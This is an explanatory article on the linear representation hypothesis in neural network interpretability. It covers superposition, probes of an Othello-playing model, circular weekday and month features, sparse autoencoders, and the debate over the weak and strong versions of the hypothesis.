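# Weak and strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis

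## The 2022 hypothesis and its link to superposition

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of their activations. It matters most in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because many of its tools look for directions and could miss anything stored in another form. The idea is older than its name. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that a language model's word vectors support a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The name caught on after Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) defined it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

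A network processes an input in layers. The units in each layer output a list of numbers called the activation vector, and the space of all such vectors is the activation space. A feature, in the broad sense, is a property of the input or an intermediate variable of the computation that the network may represent, such as a sentence being in French or a square on a game board being empty. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. The reading along a direction is its dot product with the activation vector, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A large reading means the activation vector extends far in that direction.

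Researchers look for such directions with linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a linear function fitted to activation vectors from labelled inputs to predict a chosen feature. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation vector while the network runs, to see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, so researchers don't have to name the features in advance. Probing and steering provide evidence for different things. A good probe shows that the information is present in the activation vector, but the rest of the network may not use it, so Lee and colleagues want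 to separate claims about the formation of a representation from claims about its use.

### The definition

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call a representation linear if features correspond to directions. Suppose features 1, 2 and so on have directions W₁, W₂, … and take the values x₁, x₂, … on some input. The activation vector is then

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

If a feature doubles in strength, its contribution to the activation vector doubles in length, and if two features are active together, their contributions add. The hypothesis allows a feature's value to be a very complicated function of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. It only requires the network to write that value into the activation vector linearly, by scaling and adding.

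The definition doesn't specify whether all features are linear or only some. The paper's hypothesis is that linearity is "widespread", which allows for a few important exceptions or many minor ones. The weak and strong versions of the hypothesis came two years later, as an attempt to make this explicit. The formula also assumes that each feature has a single direction, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) treated as an open question.

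The definition also doesn't settle what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three answers and were not happy with any of them. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, that excludes any unfamiliar chemical structure a protein-folding network might discover. The third answer, which they had in mind while writing, is that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, since the network under study is usually not large enough. They acknowledged that whether a representation is linear therefore "depends on what you consider to be the features".

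The main argument for expecting linear representations is that the next layer can use them directly. A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A weighted sum is a dot product, so if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron can use that direction as its weights and respond to the feature in one step. A feature in some other format would need decoding first.

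An appendix to the same paper gives an example of such a format. It packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t by rounding x down to a multiple of 1/Z and adding y/Z. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the result is t = 0.352. The first decimal digit gives x approximately, and the remaining digits give y exactly. Rescaling t cannot separate the two values, so the network would have to approximate a staircase function. By the paper's estimate, the scheme needs about 36 neurons for packing and unpacking before it begins to beat linear compression.

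So the argument is that linear codes take less computation to read and are easier to learn, but it doesn't rule out nonlinear codes. It is strongest for features that the next layer needs. If a network stores a value early and uses it only many layers later, a nonlinear code might be worth the extra computation needed to decode it. Elhage and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be common, but they called that an intuition and listed the question as open.

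### Superposition

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. A language model could use far more features than that, since it stores information about, for example, a very large number of obscure people. The two ideas in the 2022 paper are linked because the formula above works whether or not the directions are at right angles. A model can therefore represent more features than its activation space has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature disturbs the readings of the others.

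A small example represents three features in a plane, using directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. Reading a feature by taking the dot product with its direction therefore gives the feature's own value minus half the sum of the other two. A ReLU, the nonlinear function in many networks, then sets negative readings to zero.

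| Active features (value 1 each) | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference, so two dimensions can represent three features without error. When two are active, both are recovered at half strength. When all three are active, their contributions cancel, and the activation vector is the same as when none are active.

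Whether the arrangement reduces error therefore depends on sparsity, the condition that only a few of the possible features are active on any one input. If each of the three features is active with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the three overlapping directions give an expected squared error of about 0.004, summed over the features. Giving features 1 and 2 perpendicular directions and always reporting feature 3 as absent gives an error of 0.05, more than ten times as much. If each feature is active half the time, the overlapping directions give the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.5 for dropping a feature.

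Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn this trade-off by themselves. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best layout is the equilateral triangle of the example. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

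The ReLU is essential because a purely linear network cannot discard the −0.5s, so it never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are. This makes the word "linear" somewhat ambiguous. In the triangle, the network writes the features linearly, by scaling and adding, but no linear function recovers all three values exactly. Feature values of 1, 0, 0 and of 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 produce the same activation vector, and only the assumption of sparsity favours the first set of values. The 2022 definition covers how features are written, while the argument about the next layer concerns how they are read, and later work had to ask how many features a linear function can recover and with what error.

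In higher dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses an older theorem that gives a lower bound. Among ν unit vectors in m dimensions, with ν at least m, the largest overlap between any two (ignoring sign) is at least √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))). The triangle meets this bound, which is 0.5 for three vectors in a plane. As the number of vectors grows, the bound approaches 1/√m.

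The theorem implies that among 100,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the largest overlap is at least 0.1, which puts some pair about six degrees away from a right angle. The claim repeated in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), that 100 dimensions easily hold 100,000 vectors at 88 to 92 degrees to one another, therefore cannot be true of every pair. Still, if a network can tolerate a fixed small overlap, the number of directions available to it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

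Liu and colleagues tested whether real language models do this, using four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined the matrix that turns the last activation vector into scores for the next token (a word or piece of a word). This matrix has one direction per token. There are tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions in the smaller models, so some overlap is unavoidable. But the average squared overlap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m as the model's width m grows, which is what would happen if the directions were spread out to keep interference low.

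This is good evidence about one matrix, with tokens standing in for features. It is much weaker evidence about abstract features in the middle layers, where nobody has a list of the true features to count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which superposition would produce, but this can also happen in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

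### Othello and the choice of feature

A study of the board game Othello gave the clearest early demonstration that whether a representation is judged linear depends on which features researchers look for. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language-model-style network on lists of moves to predict a legal next move. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. On games that were not in the training data, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

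Li and colleagues then asked whether the network kept track of the board internally. They trained probes on its 512-entry activation vectors to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%. These results suggested that the network represented the board, but not linearly.

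In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained probes on the same network to distinguish the discs of the player whose turn it was ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), instead of black from white. Linear probes for black, white and empty had reached 62% to 75% accuracy, depending on the layer. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty started at 90.9% and were at 99% or above from the middle of the network onward. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

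A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. If mine is +1 and yours is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, then the product of the two numbers is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. No weighted sum of the two numbers equals their product in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour can fail even when the network represents both mine/yours and whose turn it is as directions. The colour probes' accuracy is consistent with this explanation. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about three times in four, close to the accuracy at which the colour probes levelled off.

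"Mine" and "yours" are more convenient features than black and white for a network that must produce legal moves for both sides in turn, because the rules are then the same on every move. Black and white had seemed the obvious features because people see the board that way, and Nanda and colleagues warned against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also described a harder case, a hypothetical network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

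If researchers may pick the feature after seeing the result, they can reinterpret almost any failure of linearity as a success. Elhage and colleagues had already conceded that even their nonlinear codes "can be seen as linear representations with more exotic features". In the Othello case, steering provides a check that does not depend on which features researchers prefer. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions and tried to change the owner of one disc in the network's internal representation of the board by adding the matching probe direction at each layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 achieved by the more elaborate nonlinear method from the original study. So the network uses these directions to choose its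 moves. It does not rely on them alone, however, since late in the game it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable.

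## May to July 2024: must a linear feature be a single direction?

The 2022 definition assumed that a feature must have a single direction. Days of the week are a natural test of this assumption because they form a cycle. If a network placed them in order along a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, even though they are consecutive days.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched language models for features that need more than one direction. The first version, from May 2024, was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They added "One-Dimensionally" because of a discussion about what "linear" should mean.

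### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some subset of possible inputs. A feature with two numbers in its list is two-dimensional. But anyone can combine two unrelated features into a pair, so the definition needs a test of whether the pair belongs together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its values splits it into parts a and b in one of two ways.

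In the first case the feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places. In the second case the feature is a mixture. On some inputs b is always zero, so the feature has fewer dimensions there, and the remaining inputs occupy a different region. A code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis is a mixture, since only one breed is active at a time. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible, and this is what they mean by a true multidimensional feature.

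Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the paper measures how closely a feature meets them. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and it is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of the active inputs that fits into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The weekday feature in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475.

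These tests are less decisive for weekdays than they may look. Seven isolated points on a circle strictly meet the definition of a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Points between the days would lower the mixture index, as Engels and colleagues note, so it matters whether the model represents anything there.

### The circles and what models do with them

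Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates without choosing them in advance. Two dictionary directions are enough to span the plane containing a circle, but both would have to be active for nearly every point on the circle. Training penalises active directions, so the dictionary is likely to contain many directions around the circle instead, with neighbours pointing almost the same way. They therefore grouped dictionary directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions after both are scaled to length 1. They then rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes.

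In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a score that combined the two indices. The paper lists several possible reasons why so few of the other groups were interpretable, including a weak clustering method and a real shortage of such features.

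A circle in a plot may have no role in the model's computation, so the next step was to intervene. The weekday prompts were questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", covering all 49 combinations of a day and a number from one to seven. The month prompts covered 144 combinations. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give.

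For the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation vectors to a circle. They moved the starting day's position on the circle to another day's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. Because they had averaged out everything else, this is good evidence that the circle's plane is sufficient for the calculation. When they tried positions off the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mostly on the angle.

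### Olah separates two claims

A circle lies in a flat plane and a linear map recovers it, so it is odd to call it non-linear. This was the point of the discussion that followed the first version of the paper by Engels and colleagues. The final version splits the hypothesis into the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and the claim that a model's activation vectors are sparse sums of these representations. Engels and colleagues dispute only the first claim. Their weekday feature occupies a small linear subspace, but it is non-linear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

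Chris Olah, the last-named author of the 2022 paper, responded in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He wrote that the 2022 definition "conflates two importantly different claims", one about features being one-dimensional and one about features behaving linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept the second as the meaning of "linear representation", with two conditions:

- Composition as addition: the network represents several features together by adding their representations.
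- Intensity as scaling: the network represents a stronger or weaker feature by making its representation longer or shorter.

His reason is that most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features turn out to be multidimensional, but if addition and scaling fail, researchers have to rethink basic matters such as how to interpret a network's weights.

The scaling condition restricts the shape of a multidimensional feature. Such a feature may form a manifold, a curved line or surface in activation space whose points represent different values. Scaling a point must change only its intensity, so all points on a ray from zero (or from some fixed offset) have the same meaning, and only a change of angle can change that meaning. The weekday feature in GPT-2 has roughly this shape. Engels and colleagues found that its largest component was an intensity, which makes the whole feature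 more like a cone than a flat ring.

Rays also make the new definition compatible with older evidence. Researchers who train a probe for one fixed property, such as "Monday", are still looking for one direction. But a continuous manifold has infinitely many rays, and none of them is special.

Researchers still disagree about whether the circles count as linear. Lee and colleagues list them as counterexamples to the claim that all features are linear, and they are right if "linear" means one direction per feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats them as compatible with linearity because an invertible linear map takes planes to planes just as it takes lines to lines.

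### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network spaces the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that adjacent days are about 51 degrees apart. The table gives each day's coordinate along Monday's direction and along a second direction at right angles to it.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's direction | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
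| Second direction | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday both have a projection of 0.62 onto Monday's direction, so that projection alone can't distinguish them. Monday at 0.62 of full strength has the same projection. Adding the projection onto a second direction identifies both the day and its intensity.

Scaling works as Olah requires. Doubling Tuesday's vector doubles both readings and leaves the angle unchanged, so the result is a stronger Tuesday.

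Adding two days can produce a third. Monday plus Wednesday gives the readings 0.78 and 0.97, a vector of length 1.25 pointing exactly at Tuesday. All seven days sum to zero. Adding a different feature, such as "the text is in French", leaves both readings unchanged if that feature's direction is at right angles to the plane. Addition is therefore safe between different features but not between values of the same feature, which is a problem only if the network has to represent two days at full strength in one activation vector.

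The example also shows why Olah considered a third condition, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity with little noise. This follows from the first two conditions for well-separated one-dimensional features, but it may not for points on a manifold, because nearby points are almost parallel. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives one exact version of the condition, in which a linear function plus a constant must recover the feature with small error on every input.

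A network could reduce the confusion by using more dimensions than the circle needs. Suppose it adds a second plane in which the days go round twice as fast, and scales the whole vector back to length 1. Tuesday's projection onto Monday's direction then falls from 0.62 to 0.20. A researcher who plotted only the first plane would see a clean circle and might dismiss the rest as noise, a mistake Olah specifically warned about. He was unsure how to formalise the third condition or whether it belonged in the definition. He was also "not at all confident" that any of his definitions would last.

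### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A plane is the span of two directions, so one can describe any multidimensional feature as a set of one-dimensional ones. Olah suggested that continuity might justify treating the whole set as a single feature. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that the space between the days has meaning.

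Engels and colleagues had run a similar test. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, near the end of the network, the representation of the early phrase lay towards Sunday and that of the late phrase towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim later tested this more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation vector in equal steps around the weekday circle at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as expected if the days are seven separate states. The stable regions extended outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel, which fits Olah's rays. The output changed more smoothly when they moved along the circle at layer 28, but layers that late mostly represent the model's output.

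They also found the time-of-day shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When a prompt required the model to predict an hour, moving along the circle barely changed the prediction, but moving in the direction outside the circle that separated late from early times changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not in the gaps between the days.

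By Olah's criterion, this makes the best-known multidimensional feature look more like seven one-dimensional features that share a plane. It doesn't undermine the intervention results, since a model can do arithmetic with seven positions on a circle without using the space between them. Weekdays may also be a poor test of continuity, because people rarely need a value between Monday and Tuesday, whereas temperatures and colours have real intermediate values.

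### Why the days lie in order

In June 2024, Jake Mendel argued in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that superposition does not fully explain how the seven day-of-the-week features are arranged in a plane. Superposition explains why their directions overlap, but not why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, since other arrangements would keep the overlaps just as small. Mendel's test is to imagine a copy of the activation space in which the same features are active on the same inputs but have different positions. If the copy would be less useful to the model, then a list of features is an incomplete explanation, even if every label is accurate.

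Mendel allowed that a more sophisticated version of superposition could include the correlations between features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that these correlations can put the features' directions in order. For each passage of Wikipedia text, they listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in it, and they trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these lists. Each word is a feature, so the true features are known. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the network's directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

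The reason is that interference can help when features are correlated. In the triangle example from 2022, an active feature only disturbed the others. Here, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually right. No two months were at right angles, yet a linear function recovered them almost perfectly (R² of 0.98), so this kind of superposition doesn't need a ReLU to remove the interference. It also takes smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires every feature's direction to have a length of about 1, while relying on correlations only requires the squared lengths to add up to the number of dimensions. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, therefore favours the correlated arrangement. As the network got more dimensions, the months moved towards right angles and the circle disappeared.

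The order alone therefore doesn't prove that a feature is multidimensional, and it doesn't require abandoning superposition. But direct co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, report that the geometry persists even after removing every sentence that contains two months. They prove that this happens if a hidden variable controls which words occur together. For months, that could be the time of year, which also affects words like "snow" and "harvest". Their explanation relies on a symmetry: how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one that predicts a spherical arrangement for objects in the night sky.

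Prieto and colleagues also describe circles that correlations do not explain. In a network trained to add numbers modulo 113, no two inputs are correlated, yet the numbers form circles because the network represents their sines and cosines along directions. Prieto and colleagues call features like these value-coding, in contrast to presence-coding features, which record whether something is there. A second network, trained to say where one US city lies relative to another, also represented each city's coordinates along directions. Its accuracy was 98% originally, 93% when they kept only the two coordinate directions, and 22% when they removed those two.

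Value-coding features are a problem for Olah's definition, under which scaling a feature should change only its intensity. A linear probe reads these features well, but scaling one changes its value or makes the value invalid. For example, doubling a cosine of 0.62 gives 1.24, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest that such features may be an exception to mathematical linearity, even though each one lies along a single direction.

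### Finding manifolds with sparse autoencoders

If some features are manifolds, a tool that describes activation vectors as sums of single directions may split each manifold into many directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) showed that an autoencoder trained on points from a circle kept improving slightly as it covered the circle with dozens of directions. In a simulation with one common manifold of an unfavourable kind, a dictionary of 100 million directions found only 3 million features, because most of the rest went to the manifold. When the toy manifolds also varied in intensity, as Olah's rays do, the improvement levelled off early and the problem did not appear. It is not yet known which case is closer to real models.

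Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They model an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which keeps Olah's addition condition but doesn't require scaling. An autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of directions, no larger than the number of dimensions in the surrounding subspace, reconstructs all of it. It tiles the manifold if different directions cover different stretches. Dilution falls between these: many redundant directions overlap, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the manifold.

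They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 and found mostly dilution. Reconstruction kept improving with more directions, well past the number that capture would need. Among the directions for calendar years, some responded to a particular last digit, and so became active once a decade, while others carried information about the decade. Together, the directions contained all the information about the manifold, but no single direction gave a sensible picture of it.

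Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why autoencoders often learn different dictionaries from one training run to the next, since there are many equally good ways to tile a curve. There is some evidence that dictionaries are more stable than this implies. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which treats single directions as the basic units, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest with about 131,000. They used models that embed whole texts, so the two results are not directly comparable.

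The results from Llama also indicate that the short list of circles from 2024 may partly reflect the search method. Bhalla and colleagues tested which similarity measures would correctly group directions for colours, days and temperatures. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed because directions that tile different parts of a manifold need not point the same way, and those that together capture it may be at right angles. Measures based on which directions are active together worked much better, and one also revealed a manifold for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard their grouping method as a workaround until there are tools that look for manifolds from the start.

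## August 2024: some features or all features?

Olah's note dealt with what it takes for one feature to be linear. Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), published on 2 August, dealt with how many features the hypothesis covers. Smith worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, though the essay gave his own views. He thought people often stated the hypothesis too vaguely to assess, and he separated two readings of it:

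- Weak version: "some or many features used by neural networks are represented as atoms" in activation space.
- Strong version: the same is true of "all (or the vast majority of) features used by neural networks".

An atom is a direction in activation space. Smith took the word from dictionary learning, the field behind sparse autoencoders, and used "feature" for whatever a direction may represent. Researchers commonly use "feature" for both, so "the model has an Arabic feature" can mean that some direction is active on Arabic text, or that the model represents the property of being Arabic. Under the strong version, nearly every feature has an atom, but people might not recognise what many atoms represent. Smith added that widening "atom" to fit Olah's broader definition of linearity would not much affect his arguments.

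Smith accepted that considerable evidence supported the weak version, but he didn't think more evidence of the same kind would establish the strong one. The strong version is a claim about a proportion, and nobody has an independent list of the features a model uses, so a thousand confirmed directions could be nearly all of them or a tiny share. The methods are also biased towards positive results. A sparse autoencoder fits directions to every activation vector, whatever the vector contains, and treats whatever they don't capture as error. When a linear probe fails, researchers can conclude that they picked the wrong feature, as they correctly did with Othello. Smith worried that researchers were treating the cases that fit as typical of how networks handle information.

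### Three claims that can come apart

Researchers using sparse autoencoders usually named two assumptions behind their work, linear representation and superposition. Smith argued that much of this work also relied on what he called the monosemanticity assumption, that each atom stands for one concept people can understand in isolation. The strong version, superposition and monosemanticity are logically independent, so a network could satisfy any two of them without the third.

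| Hypothetical network | Strong version | Superposition | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has 50 features in 100 dimensions, each with a clear meaning and a direction at right angles to the rest | True | False | True |
| Has clear features in overlapping directions, but stores other information in a nonlinear code | False | True | True |
| Stores every feature in overlapping directions, but some of them are internal counters | True | True | False |

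Smith's own example is a program that repeats a step five times and needs a variable to keep count. The variable has a simple job, but it isn't a property of the program's input or output, and nobody could say what it is for without knowing the program. A language model might keep a similar count if several of its layers applied the same operation in turn. A researcher who collected the texts on which the direction representing that count was active might find nothing in common among them. Smith couldn't point to such a counter in a real model, but he argued that it would be surprising if none existed, since models would then perform only shallow computations.

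Smith gave a milder example from small language models called Pythia. Some directions seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model processed relative clauses. But the texts that most strongly activated these directions suggested a more specific meaning. Smith concluded that a direction's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may vary between computations. A label based only on the most strongly activating texts could then be wrong for the computation being studied.

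Some recent work disputes superposition but not the idea that features are directions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. He finds that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), examined what neurons in language models contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

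Each neuron's axis in activation space is a direction, so a network of clear neurons could satisfy the strong version without superposition. But clear neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons that write into a shared activation vector with 4,096 entries, so their contributions have to overlap there.

Smith's "strong feature hypothesis" combines the strong version with the monosemanticity assumption. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of directions describes the whole computation in terms that people understand, and superposition only makes the catalogue harder to extract. Smith thought the weak version and superposition were probably enough to make sparse autoencoders useful. But some ways of evaluating them assume more. If researchers rate a dictionary by how many of its directions they can explain from the texts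 that activate them, a correctly identified loop counter lowers the score because those texts don't reveal what it does.

Smith wasn't sure how many people would defend the strong feature hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but he thought research plans often depended on it. He also saw it in the 2022 suggestion that a feature is a property a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. That suggestion assumes that such properties exist and that each would get its own atom.

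### No natural list of concepts

Monosemanticity requires a way to decide what counts as one concept. Smith asked whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". He doubted that the world divides naturally into simple concepts, and thought it even less likely that a trained network would follow such a division.

His clearest example is a model that represents three shapes in three colours. The model uses six directions and represents a red circle by adding "red" to "circle". A large enough autoencoder could instead learn nine directions, one for each combination. Both sets of directions reconstruct the activation vectors perfectly.

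The usual training objective can favour the nine-direction dictionary, because it penalises the number of active directions or their total strength. Suppose the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A red circle then needs two active directions in the six-direction dictionary, each with strength 1, but only one in the nine-direction dictionary, with strength √2, or about 1.41. The difference in size grows quickly with more attributes and values. Five attributes with ten values each need 50 directions if the dictionary keeps them separate and 100,000 if it lists every combination.

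At the time, Anthropic's largest dictionary had 34 million directions, and its researchers speculated that there could be orders of magnitude more features. Smith replied that a bigger dictionary may only be more fine-grained. Leo Gao of OpenAI had pointed out that, in the extreme, an autoencoder could learn one direction for every data point. Smith compared this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and can't see that the result is the opposite of a number system.

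This is a strong objection to using dictionary size as a measure of progress. It doesn't count against the strong version, because all six features in the example have directions. Steering could also show that the six features are the better description. If replacing "red" with "blue" has the right effect on circles, triangles and squares, the model is treating colour as a separate variable. It is harder to think of an experiment that would show that "dog" is one concept rather than many, since a model could use both "dog" and "greyhound".

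In the comments, Smith suggested that if there is a true set of features, as the strong version holds, a wide enough or well-tuned autoencoder ought to converge on it, perhaps with a sudden change in its error as the settings vary. He knew of no evidence that this happened, even in toy models. Later work makes that lack of evidence less informative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features used to build artificial data, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The true features were there to be found, so the failure was in the autoencoders. A similar failure on a real model therefore can't show that the model has no true features.

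### What a feature leaves unexplained

One could explain how a model recognises Arabic by saying that it has an Arabic feature. Smith thought this explanation revealed something about the format in which the model stores the result, but left open how the model arrives at it. The feature might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar, which would be much harder to explain. In a later review of his own essay, Smith put the objection more forcefully by asking, if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, "how does the concept feature understand the concept?" He now thinks this objection was probably always fatal to versions of the strong feature hypothesis that include monosemanticity.

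A reasonable reply is that the model could compute the Arabic feature from simpler features in earlier layers, and those from still simpler ones, until the regress ends at the letters of the input. But that explanation consists largely of the steps between features, which a list of features leaves out. The objection therefore shows that a list of labelled directions is not a complete explanation, but it doesn't settle whether the network stores all its intermediate results as directions.

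Smith's other main argument is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. He took it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the assumption that there is "no computation without representation". An explicit representation is a distinct part of a system that stands for something, like a cell in a spreadsheet. Knowledge is tacit if the system is disposed to behave in the right way but no part of it encodes the knowledge separately.

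A person or machine choosing a legal chess move probably has some internal representation of the board, but still has to work out which moves are legal on that board, which is the same problem again. At some point the system must act correctly without relying on another representation. For example, a network might have a direction for "knight on g1", another for "a move to f3 is legal", and a weight connecting them, with similar weights for other squares. It would follow the rule for knights even though none of its directions represented that rule.

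Smith's other chess example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It might choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better expected result. The program must record that choice somewhere, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. The example is good evidence that systems can have tacit knowledge, but weaker evidence about activation spaces, because AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that runs outside the network. Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights.

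Whether tacit knowledge contradicts the strong version depends on what counts as a feature. If a feature is an intermediate variable that the network computes, the rule for knights is not a feature when it is stored only in the weights, and the strong version can still be true. If features include everything the network knows, the strong version is false if any of that knowledge is tacit.

Smith's argument most weakens the common inference that many more directions remain to be found, which some drew from models' ability to recall many facts with no known direction. The inference holds only if a model needs a direction for each fact it can recall.

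### Listing every feature to prove safety

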